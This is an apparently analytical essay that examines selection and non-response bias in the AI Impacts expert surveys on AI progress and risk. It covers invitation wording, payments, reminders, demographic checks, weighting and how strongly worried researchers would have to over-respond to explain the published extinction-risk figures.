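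But the evidence for the 10% estimate is very weak. Even if the twelve had been a random sample of non-respondents, two out of twelve would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 48%. At 48%, under the same extreme assumption about their answers, the mean would be below 10% and the median would fall to about the current 15th percentile. The twelve were also far from a random sample, since they were fewer than one in a thousand of the people who didn't answer in 2024, and people with a complaint have more reason than others to click on such a link. On the other hand, AI Impacts points out that an innocent explanation can hide a difference of opinion. Someone who says "I don't have time" might have found the time if they had been more concerned about AI.

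Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the survey for leaving out the AI ethics conferences, ignored her 2023 invitation for a reason unrelated to the topic. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to emails from strangers "asking me to do more work". She suspects that surveys like this one mainly reach people who have fewer emails to answer or are keen to have their voices heard, and that respondents are therefore more junior.

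According to *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. For someone as busy as Mitchell, sixteen minutes is a lot to give, and a vague email offers little in return. A more specific email might have persuaded her or put her off, but she didn't answer the vague one anyway. Vagueness can therefore reduce selection by opinion without reducing selection by workload, and selection by workload is also selection by opinion if busy researchers think differently about risk. A brief telephone or email follow-up with a random sample of non-respondents would give a better idea of their reasons than an optional link, though many of them would presumably ignore the follow-up too.

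### Two contrasting invitations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited AI researchers to interviews with an email that revealed somewhat more about the topic than AI Impacts' did. It described a study of how researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field", and one of its sample questions was about AI's largest benefits and risks, though it didn't use the words "AI safety". Gates recalls that usually less than 5% of the sample from NeurIPS and ICML responded. The 2022 ESPAI, which invited authors from the same two conferences, got 8–9% even before reminders.

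The difference does not show that the vaguer wording had an effect, because an interview is a bigger favour to ask than a short questionnaire, and Gates did not test different versions of the email. Gates believes the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. None of those traits is obviously connected to opinions about AI risk, so a sample can be unusual in many ways without being unusually worried.

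The Harvard event in March 2026 was at the opposite extreme, since its topic was explicit. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Much of the gap between the audience's median of 40% to 60% and the ESPAI's 5% comes from differences in the respondents and the questions, not from the announcement. Only 9% of the 89 attendees in the main analysis were faculty or academic researchers, about half worked outside academia and 15% were retired, so the audience was not a sample of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which removes regulation as a reason for optimism. They also chose from seven ranges, with labels such as "roughly a coin flip", whereas the ESPAI's respondents typed in a number.

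The same event allows a slightly cleaner comparison, because the organisers also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The groups differ in age and the polls in date, but wording cannot explain the gap. This suggests that a prominently announced topic can attract a very unrepresentative audience. However, attending an evening lecture requires much more interest than answering an email, so naming risk in the ESPAI invitation would probably have a far smaller effect.

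### A test of the wording

To measure the effect, AI Impacts would have to send two versions of the email to randomly chosen halves of the same list, one with the usual description and one that openly mentioned extinction risk. No such test on AI researchers appears to have been published. The two halves would have the same opinions on average, so any difference between their answers, beyond chance, would come from the wording, and AI Impacts could measure it without knowing what the non-respondents thought.

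The existing list is long enough for the trial. In 2023 the answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Each version would need about 920 answers to that question for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the means. If 15% responded and every respondent saw the question, that would take about 12,300 invitations in total, fewer than the 18,459 that arrived in 2023. A smaller trial could still rule out a difference as large as ten points.

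A clear difference would show that announcing the topic matters and that the vague wording prevents at least some of the bias. No difference could mean that researchers don't consider the topic when deciding whether to take a sixteen-minute survey, which would be good news for the ESPAI. It could also mean that so many of them already recognise the survey that the wording no longer hides the topic. To distinguish these possibilities, AI Impacts could look separately at authors receiving their first invitation, and add a third version of the invitation without names or links.

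### Vagueness and informed consent

Keeping the topic vague has an ethical drawback, because people should know what they are agreeing to. "The future of AI progress" describes the survey accurately but incompletely, since the questions also cover AI's social impact and AI safety. A vague invitation changes the sample only if some people decide differently than they would have with full information, so the omission matters most to those people. If a sceptic who would have refused a survey about extinction agrees to answer this one, the results become more representative, but only because the invitation left out something the sceptic would have wanted to know.

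The possible harm to respondents is small. The survey is anonymous and takes about 15 minutes, and they can stop at any time. Grace and colleagues also invited questions in an announcement before the survey and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote to them. Respondents could skip every question except the one about the long-run effects of HLMI, so those who objected to its mention of extinction had to answer anyway or leave. Requiring an answer to this question is hard to reconcile with the vague invitation. Making it optional would lose few answers, since respondents answer nearly all the questions that they are free to skip.

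The Ethics Committee of the University of Bonn approved the 2023 survey "and its implementation", which presumably includes the invitation emails. Grace and colleagues do not say whether the committee considered the vague wording separately. The approval is some evidence that the procedure was acceptable, but it does not show whether the wording reduced the bias.

The names, affiliations and links in the invitation hint at the topic, but they also let recipients find out who is asking and what the team has done before. Removing them all might hide the topic better, but the email would be less honest and would look more like spam. It might be better to keep the invitation vague and describe the full range of topics at the end of the survey, with an option to withdraw one's answers. AI Impacts would then learn how many respondents object once they know what the survey is about, although it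 would still not hear from people who recognised the topic and deleted the email.

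## Does paying researchers bring in those who are not worried?

AI Impacts pays respondents because a vague email may keep sceptics from deleting an invitation on sight but gives them no reason to accept it. In 2023 it promised respondents $50, or a charitable donation of the same value, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. More people replied when they were offered money, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published any evidence that the extra respondents were less worried about AI.

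### Why money might reduce the bias

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe may answer a survey without payment because they want to share their concern. A payment of $50 could also attract colleagues who rarely think about the subject and so lack that motive. Grace and colleagues expected payment to attract people more or less regardless of their opinions. The leverage theory described in the previous section goes further, implying that money should matter most to people who have no other reason to answer, as Groves, Singer and Corning found for people who weren't involved in their community.

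If AI researchers behave in the same way, payment reduces the bias. But payment can also double the response rate without changing the bias. Suppose that in the invented survey, 20% of the 250 worried researchers and 4% of the 750 others would answer for free.

| Effect of the payment | Worried researchers who respond | Others who respond | Overall response rate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
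| No payment | 20% | 4% | 8% | 17.5% |
| Doubles response in both groups | 40% | 8% | 16% | 17.5% |
| Adds eight percentage points in both groups | 28% | 12% | 16% | 13.8% |
| Persuades only the others | 20% | 14.7% | 16% | 11.3% |

The true mean is 10%, so the unpaid survey is 7.5 points too high. If payment doubles everyone's chance of answering, worried researchers remain five times as likely to answer as the others, and the error stays the same. If payment raises both groups' response rates by eight percentage points, the error falls by half. The error nearly disappears if payment raises the response rate only among researchers who aren't worried.

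To support paying respondents, Grace and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Marinescu and colleagues, *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*. Employer reviews have a lot of selection bias for incentives to correct, because people usually write them unprompted and employees with moderate opinions have little reason to bother. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach and hides the topic, so its surveys should have less selection bias for payment to correct.

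Survey methodologists have generally found that cash in advance raises response more than the same amount promised on completion, and that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. They know much less about whether incentives reduce bias, since they rarely know what the non-respondents would have said. AI Impacts promised $50 on completion, so recipients had to trust an email from people most of them had never met. Paying $50 in advance to all 18,459 working addresses would have cost more than $900,000. Sending each a $5 gift card in advance would have cost about $92,000, close to what AI Impacts actually spent on rewards, but sending that many would have been a lot of work.

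### The 2023 pilot

AI Impacts tested the payment on a small part of its list before inviting everyone else. It put all 20,066 addresses in random order, then offered payment to the first 1,003 and nothing to the next 1,003 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). It sent both groups invitations on 11 October and a reminder two days later. By 15 October it had seen enough to decide to offer payment to everyone, including the unpaid group.

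Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates" but don't give the two rates. The team assigned the groups at random, so the payment is the obvious explanation for a large difference. If about 920 addresses in each group worked, even a gap of around three percentage points would have been hard to attribute to chance. However, the decision relied on only four days of replies. Some people who answered quickly for $50 might have answered a week later without payment, in which case the pilot overstates how much the payment raised the final response rate.

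A bigger limitation is that the pilot measured how many people replied, although the purpose of paying them was to change who replied. To see whether payment did that, AI Impacts would have to compare the risk estimates of the paid and unpaid groups. Grace and colleagues don't appear to report such a comparison in either version of their paper. If the paid group gave clearly lower estimates, payment would be bringing in researchers who are less worried, and the unpaid group's estimates would be biased upwards. Equal estimates would be harder to interpret, because the mean in the table also stays the same when payment doubles the response rate among both worried and unworried researchers.

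Because the unpaid group was later offered $50 too, the two groups' final response rates and answers can't isolate the effect of the money. Only replies from the first few days, before that offer, can show this effect, and there weren't many. Even if 15% of each group had answered by then, that would be about 140 people per group, of whom about 66 would have seen the general extinction question. With the spread of answers in the 2023 survey, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight points between the two groups' means on that question. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome would be better for this comparison because every respondent had to answer it.

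Some researchers presumably ignored the unpaid invitation and the first reminder, then answered once they were offered $50. This group is useful because these are the people the payment is meant to reach. They had also received more reminders by then, so AI Impacts would need to compare them with people in the paid group who answered equally late. The numbers would again be small, but AI Impacts could make the comparison from existing data if it kept its records of who was in which group.

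The early unpaid replies could also test another argument from AI Impacts. In its FAQ, Grace argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit on reaching those questions, yet 95% of respondents finished. But respondents who are paid $50 for finishing have a good reason to put up with questions they find silly, so the low drop-out rate is weaker evidence than it seems. If about 95% of the early unpaid respondents also finished, the payment would be a much weaker objection to Grace's argument.

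### Payments in the other rounds

There is much less evidence for the other rounds. AI Impacts doesn't state a payment in its report on the 2022 survey. It says in its FAQ that it has experimented over the years with how much to pay, but gives an amount only for 2023.

Grace has said informally that the team tried paying $100 the year before, apparently in the 2022 round, and that this had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She gave no group sizes or response rates. If she tested the payment in the same way as the logos, in small batches sent one after another, the result is weak evidence. With two batches of 200, for instance, chance could produce a difference of five or six percentage points in either direction, which could hide a real increase from 8% to 12%.

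A larger reward could put people off. A stranger's email offering $100 for 15 minutes looks more like a scam than one offering $50, and some researchers may feel that a large payment is meant to buy their opinion. I think it's more likely that the extra $50 made little difference and the apparent drop was noise, but finding out would take a proper trial.

The missing amounts also make it harder to explain why the response rate has fallen each round. If AI Impacts reduced the reward in 2024, that could explain part of that year's fall. It might also explain part of the rise in the median on the general extinction question, if the smaller reward mainly deterred uninterested people. If the reward stayed at $50, the fall needs another explanation, such as fatigue or recognition of the survey. AI Impacts could settle whether the reward changed by publishing the amount for each round.

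### Who can collect the money, and who wants it

AI Impacts lists the 2023 rewards as a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities. The options depended on the respondent's country, which the payment service identified from their IP address. In some countries only the donation was available, as the invitation warned. The service didn't allow some participants to receive anything.

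These restrictions weaken the argument that payment attracts researchers regardless of their views on AI risk. Almost everyone can use $50, but a donation appeals mainly to people who care about charity, and they may think differently from their colleagues about large risks. Grace and colleagues don't name the donation-only countries. If several are in Asia, the restriction probably lowers the published risk figures, because respondents who had studied in Asia saw a higher risk of extinction. It would then counteract the bias that critics worry about.

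The value of the reward also depends on a person's income. Fifty dollars for 16 minutes is almost $190 an hour. For a doctoral student living on $40,000 a year, it is about two and a half hours' pay. A company researcher on $500,000 earns more than that, about $67, in the time the survey takes. Payment could therefore widen the gap in response rates between academia, where the rate was higher, and industry. This would matter more if the two groups' median estimates of extinction risk differed.

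Some respondents may not have taken the money. In the FAQ, AI Impacts describes spending $100,000 and having to send $50 to 2,000 people, but 2,778 people responded. The $100,000 and 2,000 are round numbers, and the 2,000 may be imprecise. If these figures are about right, several hundred respondents did not collect a reward, either because they couldn't or because they chose not to. Comparing their answers with those of the people who did would give a rough idea of whether money attracts people with different opinions.

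The $50 payment also affects how impressive a 15% response rate is. Critics of the survey doubt that other large surveys pay anything like that much, so a rate that looks normal beside theirs may be low for a survey that pays $50. This is a fair objection to the comparison with Hamilton's 199 surveys. But the payment could only influence researchers who read the offer. Many probably never opened the emails, and we can't infer from their failure to reply how they would respond to $50 or what they think of AI risk.

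### The announcement and the reminders

People who don't open one email may open the next. In 2023, Grace and colleagues sent most people on their list six emails in two weeks: an announcement on 10 October, the invitation on 15 October, and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. The pilot groups, who heard from the team earlier, got seven. The survey closed on 24 October.

The announcement let recipients raise concerns before deciding whether to take part, and it may have made the invitation look less like spam. It also gave them five more days in which they could look up the organisers and work out the topic, which had been described only vaguely. Every address on the list received the announcement, so there is no comparison group to show whether it helped.

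The evidence for reminders is better, because the response rate roughly doubled after several reminders in 2022. Some late replies would have come in anyway, but the reminders probably produced close to half of the responses. In 2023 the main group had only nine days to respond, compared with 52 days in 2022 and 56 in 2016. Researchers who were travelling or had a paper deadline could easily have missed the survey, which may explain part of that year's lower response rate.

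As with money, a reminder reduces bias only if it brings in a different mix of people. Suppose the first email in the invented survey gets answers from 45 worried researchers and 45 others, giving a mean of 15%. If reminders double the response in both groups, the mean stays at 15%. If the 90 newcomers are instead a random sample of everyone who hasn't yet answered, only about 20 of them will be worried, and the mean will fall to about 12%. Inattention seems to have little to do with opinions about AI, so the second case is plausible for people who overlooked the first email. It is less plausible for people who read it and weren't interested, since the reminder repeats an offer they have already turned down.

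AI Impacts could compare the risk estimates of people who answered before the first reminder with those of people who answered in the last two days. A lower mean in the later group would suggest that people who never answered are even less worried. Similar means would be weak evidence against this, because people who answer after a fourth reminder may differ from those who ignore every reminder.

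### Paying a small sample much more

After the 2023 results came out, a critic suggested that AI Impacts instead pick about 4,000 researchers at random and offer each far more, for example $100, in the hope of getting a higher response rate at a lower cost. Grace replied with her remark about the failed $100 offer. The critic doubted that more money had really lowered the response rate and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

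The table below compares some versions of the two designs. It assumes that every respondent collects the reward and answers the general extinction question, and that respondents' mean estimate is five points higher than non-respondents'. Apart from the 15% in the first row, the response rates are invented.

| Offer | Response rate | Respondents | Cost of rewards | Bias in the mean | Random error |
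|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to 18,459 people | 15% | 2,778 | $138,900 | 4.3 points | ±0.9 points |
| $100 to 4,000 people | 15% | 600 | $60,000 | 4.3 points | ±1.8 points |
| $100 to 4,000 people | 30% | 1,200 | $120,000 | 3.5 points | ±1.3 points |
| $500 to 500 people | 50% | 250 | $125,000 | 2.5 points | ±2.9 points |

If $100 does not raise the response rate above what $50 gets, the smaller survey saves money and bothers far fewer people, but it has the same bias and more random error. At a 30% response rate, it costs slightly less than the 2023 design and has somewhat less bias. It costs more than the 2023 design only if more than about 35% of the 4,000 people invited respond. Very large payments reduce the bias further, but they shrink the sample so much that random error becomes the bigger problem. The smaller survey would also collect too few answers for a questionnaire that shows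 most questions to only a fraction of respondents.

I think high payments are better used to measure the bias, while everyone else still gets $50. Grace has since moved in this direction. In the FAQ, AI Impacts lists non-response bias among the survey's most serious limitations and suggests "paying some respondents much more than $50" and estimating the effect.

Suppose AI Impacts offered $300 to 500 people chosen at random and 40% of them accepted. The 200 rewards would cost $60,000, and the sample would be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points from the main survey. The organisers could then work out what the people persuaded by the extra money think. Let r₁ and R₁ be the response rate and mean estimate at $50, and r₂ and R₂ the same figures at $300. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $300, the mean among the extra respondents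 is:

E = (r₂ × R₂ − r₁ × R₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

With the 2023 figures for the main survey, r₁ is 0.15 and R₁ is 16.2%. If the mean in the $300 group were 11%, E, the mean among the extra respondents, would be (0.40 × 11 − 0.15 × 16.2) / 0.25, or about 7.9%. If the 60% who still refused had the same mean as the extra respondents, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9%, and the published figure would be seven points too high. If the $300 group also averaged about 16%, the people persuaded by the larger payment would be about as worried as those who answer for $50. That would be much stronger evidence against a large bias than anything the 2023 pilot could provide.

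The calculation fails if a large reward puts some people off, as may have happened in Grace's $100 trial, because the $300 group would then lack some of the people who would answer for $50. Colleagues who compared emails might also resent being offered different amounts. The estimate for the remaining 60% would still be an extrapolation. Many of them may never have seen the offer, but a researcher who objects to the survey on principle, as Thomas Dietterich did, is unlikely to take part for $300.

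## Do those who answer resemble those who do not?

Payments and reminders can raise the response rate without changing who responds, so survey teams also run representativeness checks, which compare respondents with some of the non-respondents on traits that anyone can find online, such as where they work. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to respond to the 2023 ESPAI. Correcting for this would barely change the risk figures. But these traits poorly predict who is worried about AI, so the check cannot rule out a bias in opinion.

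The team draws one random sample of respondents and another of non-respondents, since looking up thousands of people by hand would take too long. It searches university pages, LinkedIn and Google Scholar for the same facts about everyone in both samples. It then compares the samples and asks whether the traits that differ also predict opinion. For a trait that divides researchers into two groups, the error in the published mean is:

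error = (trait's share of respondents − trait's share of those invited) × gap between the two groups' means

Suppose 30% of the invited researchers work in industry but only 20% of the respondents do, and industry researchers' mean estimate is five points higher than everyone else's. The published mean is then half a point too low. If the two groups had the same mean, the imbalance would not bias the result. This calculation assumes that respondents and non-respondents within each group have the same mean estimate, which cannot be tested by comparing the makeup of the respondents with that of the invited researchers.

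### The 2016 and 2019 checks

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. (The paper counts 352 respondents elsewhere, so the 406 may include people who left the questionnaire unfinished.) They found only small differences in citations, gender, country of origin and seniority, which they measured as years since starting a PhD. They concluded that these traits could not be causing a large bias, but that unmeasured traits might be.

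That conclusion is fair, although samples of this size have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a trait that half of researchers share. Country of origin, inferred from the location of a person's undergraduate university, had the strongest link to opinion. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. If the Asian share of respondents were five points too low and the North American share five points too high, a simple average of the forecasts would be about two years too late.

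The 2016 comparison left out workplace. Grace and colleagues report that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry (some evidently did both), but give no such figures for non-respondents. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a multiple regression, which estimates how each trait is related to responding while holding the others constant. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, which combine how much researchers publish with how often others cite them. Gender hardly differed, and men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

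Zhang and colleagues' main forecasts use only 296 of the 524 responses, mostly because 214 people skipped the forecasting questions. Even if the 524 respondents resemble the invited researchers, the 296 may not. The number of non-respondents is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report contacting 2,652 authors, but a companion paper on the same survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives 3,030. If failed email addresses explain the difference, some of the apparent non-respondents never had a chance to answer.

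Zhang and colleagues also wrote to the 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Of those who replied, 14% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. This difference was statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the traits, none was significant. Only about 12 of the 84 had an undergraduate degree from Asia, so the regression could easily have missed a real effect.

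Both survey teams gave every respondent equal weight when they combined the forecasts, so the published dates are not corrected for the differences the teams found.

### The 2023 check

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, the year they started a PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They report four differences, and the last two columns of the table give the response rates these imply, taking 15% as the overall rate.

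| Group | Reported figure | Response rate if the figure is relative to all invitees | Response rate if it compares shares of respondents and non-respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Women | 66% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10.4% | not described this way |
| Asia | 84% | 12.6% | not described this way |

The table has two response-rate columns because the wording changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues describe all four figures relative to the "base rate", the response rate among everyone invited. In the 2025 journal version, they instead describe industry researchers as "61% as common among respondents as non-respondents" and reword the figure for women in the same way, but leave the other two descriptions unchanged. The two definitions differ slightly because the base rate includes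 respondents as well as non-respondents, but switching between them changes the estimated response rates by only about half a percentage point.

The meaning of "Asia" is also unclear. Both versions refer to "people in Asia", but AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the 84% applies to people who did their undergraduate studies there. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California would count only under the FAQ's description. That description is more useful here because the survey's results on opinion by region also use the place of undergraduate study.

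Comparing a group's response rate with the base rate understates the gap between that group and everyone else. If industry researchers made up 30% of the invited authors and responded at 61% of the base rate, the other 70% must have responded at about 117% of it. Their response rate would be 17.5%, almost twice the industry rate.

The figures are also less precise than they look, especially for women, who made up only about one in ten of the people sampled. If women made up 11% of the 589 non-respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 66% figure would be about 43% to 101%. Women may have been anywhere from less than half as common among respondents as among non-respondents to equally common.

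Grace and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version, but not in that of the preprint, that "most groups responded at similar rates". This is loosely true. Men, for example, must have responded at close to the overall rate if they were 90% of the list, and the lack of a figure for PhD start year suggests that it made less difference. But industry researchers were about 40% less likely to respond than the average invitee, which a reader of the abstract would not expect. A better summary would be that response rates differed noticeably between groups but that this had little effect on the main results.

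### Do the under-represented groups think differently?

Grace and colleagues also compared opinions by workplace and place of undergraduate study. The table shows each group's median answers on the extinction questions and on two of the five possible outcomes of HLMI.

| Group | Extinction questions | "Extremely bad" outcome | "Extremely good" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5% | 5% | 10% |
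| Industry | 5% | 5% | 12.75% |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Undergraduate study in North America | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Respondents who had studied in Europe also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions.

Workplace had the largest effect on response, but correcting for it would leave the overall median at 5%, because the median was 5% in both academia and industry. The mean could still shift, since groups with equal medians can have different means.

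Highly cited researchers are less likely to respond, but this has little effect on the results because they answer much like everyone else. If a fifth of the invited authors had at least 1,000 citations, correcting for their lower response rate would raise the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, the evidence on their opinions may come from few people. A chart of HLMI forecasts by citation count covers only 229 respondents, about as many as expected if the team had citation counts only for the 369 people in its sample.

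Correcting for gender would probably lower the mean risk estimate, because women tended to assign lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If women were 10% of those invited and 6.6% of respondents, and their mean estimate was five percentage points lower than men's, the published mean would be about 0.2 points too high.

The preprint says that most of the other traits "showed minimal influence" on respondents' opinions about HLMI. The journal version says only that most had no statistically significant association with those opinions. The new wording is better because a sample of a few hundred people can miss a real difference of several points.

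Region is the main exception. AI Impacts argues that because people who studied in Asia responded less often and were more worried, an unbiased survey would make AI look "sooner and more risky". The evidence on timing is fairly strong, because this group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than respondents from elsewhere. The evidence on risk is mixed. The group's median was twice as high on the extinction questions, but the same as everyone else's for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, and they were more hopeful about extremely good outcomes.

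### Weighting the 2023 answers by region

Weighting corrects an imbalance by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Each group's weight is its share of those invited divided by its share of respondents. Of the 1,609 people in the 2023 paper's chart of HLMI forecasts by region, 624 had studied in Asia. The weights below are based on the assumptions that respondents as a whole had the same regional mix as the people in that chart and that the 84% figure refers to undergraduate study.

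| Undergraduate study | Share of respondents | Response relative to base rate | Estimated share of those invited | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 38.8% | 84% | 46.2% | 1.19 |
| Elsewhere | 61.2% | 114% | 53.8% | 0.88 |

Weighting raises the Asian group's share by 7.4 percentage points. If that group's mean estimate of extinction risk were five points higher than everyone else's, the overall mean would rise by about 0.4 points, from 16.2% to 16.6%. The 11-year gap in HLMI dates, applied to a simple average, would make the forecast about ten months earlier.

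The median is a little harder to work out because it depends on how many people give each answer. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose the share was 55% in the Asian group and therefore about 42% among the others. Weighting would raise the overall share to 48%, which is still less than half, so the median would probably stay at 5%. For this weighting to raise the share to 50% and the median to 10%, the two groups would have to differ by about 41 points instead of 13.

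The correction therefore raises the estimated risk slightly, whereas critics who think the survey exaggerates concern would expect it to lower the estimate. Weighting for gender would offset some of the increase. Ideally a team would weight by all the traits together, because they overlap. If many industry researchers are also highly cited men, correcting for each trait separately could count the same imbalance twice.

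Survey companies routinely weight polls of the general public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, uses weights from the polling firm YouGov to match its sample of the US public to the adult population. Weighting the ESPAI would take little work, since the 2023 check already produced most of the necessary figures. Publishing a weighted version beside the original would show how much the measured traits affect the results.

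### A sample can match on every trait and still be biased

None of this corrects the bias that arises if worried researchers respond more often than others within each group. In the invented survey from earlier sections, 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others respond, which makes the published mean five points too high. Suppose half of the worried researchers and half of the others work in industry. Industry researchers then make up half of the list and half of the respondents, so the sample would match the list on workplace. Weighting by workplace would therefore leave the five-point error unchanged.

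Weighting corrects little of the error even if industry researchers are more likely than academics to be worried. Suppose 30% of industry researchers are worried, compared with 20% of academics. The survey would then receive 80 answers from industry and 70 from academia, making industry 53% of respondents and 50% of the list. A check with a few hundred people in each sample could easily miss so small a difference. If the team noticed it and weighted the answers accordingly, the mean would fall only from 15% to 14.9%, leaving almost all of the error.

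Weighting works well when a trait predicts both who responds and what they think. The traits in the 2023 check predict response moderately and opinion about extinction poorly. Answers to the general extinction question vary so widely that even if researchers who studied in Asia gave answers averaging five points higher than everyone else's, region would account for only about 1% of the variation. The known imbalances therefore bias the results little. But a sample balanced on these traits would also do little to rule out selection bias, because professors of the same age, with similar jobs and citation counts, can disagree completely about whether AI threatens humanity.

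A better check would use public information more closely related to researchers' views on AI risk. Two widely publicised letters about AI safety appeared in 2023, before that year's survey, and AI Impacts could look up how many respondents and non-respondents had signed them. It could also compare how many had written papers on AI safety. If 4% of respondents and 1% of non-respondents had signed a letter, that would suggest the selection bias that critics suspect. Equal shares would be more reassuring than equal citation counts, although most researchers probably signed neither letter, whatever they thought about the risk.

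### Guesswork and missing data

Even the data the teams did compare are partly guesswork. Grace and colleagues describe their 2023 data as "best guesses from available public data". Someone had to infer gender, decide how to count a professor who also works for a company, and find out when people started their PhDs. For the 2016 survey, the team collected citation counts and seniority in February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed. That delay should matter little if it affected respondents and non-respondents equally.

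Random mistakes in classifying researchers make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 30% of non-respondents and 18.3% of respondents really work in industry, so industry researchers are 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If the people looking them up put one in ten in the wrong category, the figures become 34% and 24.6%, and the ratio rises to 72%. The true difference between industry and academia could therefore be larger than the published one.

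Other mistakes could exaggerate the differences. Coders who know which people responded may unconsciously judge doubtful cases differently, and Grace and colleagues don't say whether they hid this information from coders. Some data may also be missing, because doctoral students without a website or a Google Scholar profile are harder to look up than professors, and people who have changed jobs may have outdated pages. If the team left such people out, and they were more common among non-respondents, the remaining non-respondents would look more senior than non-respondents as a whole. This could explain part of the difference in citations. Grace and colleagues don't report how many facts were missing for each group.

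### Comparing opinions directly

Survey teams know the opinions of one kind of non-respondent, those who answered an earlier round. Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of the replies to the same person's earlier answers. In 2016, these 49 people collectively put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2062, compared with 2058 for all the 2016 respondents. People who expected AI to advance quickly don't seem to have been especially likely to reply again, though 49 is too few to be confident.

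AI Impacts could test whether concern about AI risk affects who responds to its surveys. Many of the 2,778 people who responded in 2023 were presumably invited again in 2024, and some did not respond. If AI Impacts can still link names to answers, it could compare the 2023 risk estimates of those who responded again with the estimates of those who did not. A higher mean among those who responded again would be direct evidence that worried researchers respond more readily. The comparison would leave out people who have never taken the survey, who may be the most sceptical, but it would measure opinion rather than infer it from job titles.

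AI Impacts wrote its FAQ before releasing the 2024 results, and describes a comparison with non-respondents there only for 2023. It is not clear whether it has made one for 2024, when the response rate fell and the general extinction median rose to 10%. A comparison would be especially useful for that round because a fairly small change in who responded could have moved the median. If the share of respondents giving at least 10% had risen three points from its 2023 level of 47%, the median would have doubled to 10%. A change in region alone is unlikely to have caused this, because the Asian share of respondents would have had to grow by about 23 percentage points, given the 13-point difference assumed above.

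## Could extra participation by worried researchers explain the reported risk figures?

Job titles and citation counts are weak indicators of who fears AI, so the demographic checks don't test the main suspicion about the ESPAI, that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Another approach is to estimate how much more likely they would have to be to respond to produce the published figures. A fairly small difference in response rates would be enough to put the true median a few percentage points below the reported 5%. Only a very large difference could account for most of the reported concern, and several pieces of evidence count against one that large.

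### What the data alone allow

In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of them, or about 1,560 people, gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Nobody knows what the owners of the other 15,755 working addresses would have answered. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if all of them would have given less than 5%, to 94%, if all of them would have given 5% or more. Non-respondents make up most of the list, so their answers could put the median almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

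To estimate the typical researcher's view, we need to assume how non-respondents differ from respondents, and the difference doesn't have to be large to matter. The median for everyone invited stays at 5% or more only if at least 48.7% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, a share just nine points below that of respondents.

### How much selection would it take?

Call researchers "worried" if they put the risk at or above some threshold, such as 5%. Let p be their share of respondents, and let k be their relative response rate, meaning how many times as likely they are to respond as everyone else. If s is their true share of the people invited, respondents contain worried researchers and others in the ratio k × s to 1 − s. Solving for s gives:

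s = p / (p + k × (1 − p))

In the invented survey from earlier sections, worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others and made up half of the respondents. The formula gives their true share as 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.5), or 25%. If 40% of respondents are worried, the true share is 31% when worried researchers are 1.5 times as likely to respond (k = 1.5), 25% when k is 2, and 18% when k is 3.

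The response rate does not appear in the formula, although a low one leaves more room for a large k.

A median is at or above a threshold when at least half of the people are at or above it. Setting s to one half shows that the true median stays at or above the threshold only if k is at most p / (1 − p). The table's last column gives this limit.

| Result | Share of respondents | True share if k = 1.5 | True share if k = 2 | True share if k = 3 | Limit on k |
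|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, 2023 | 57.8% | 48% | 41% | 31% | 1.37 |
| At least 10% for an "extremely bad" outcome, 2023 | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% | 0.61 |
| At least 10% on the general extinction question, 2023 | 47% | 37% | 31% | 23% | 0.89 |
| At least 10% on the general extinction question, 2024 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% | 1.04 |

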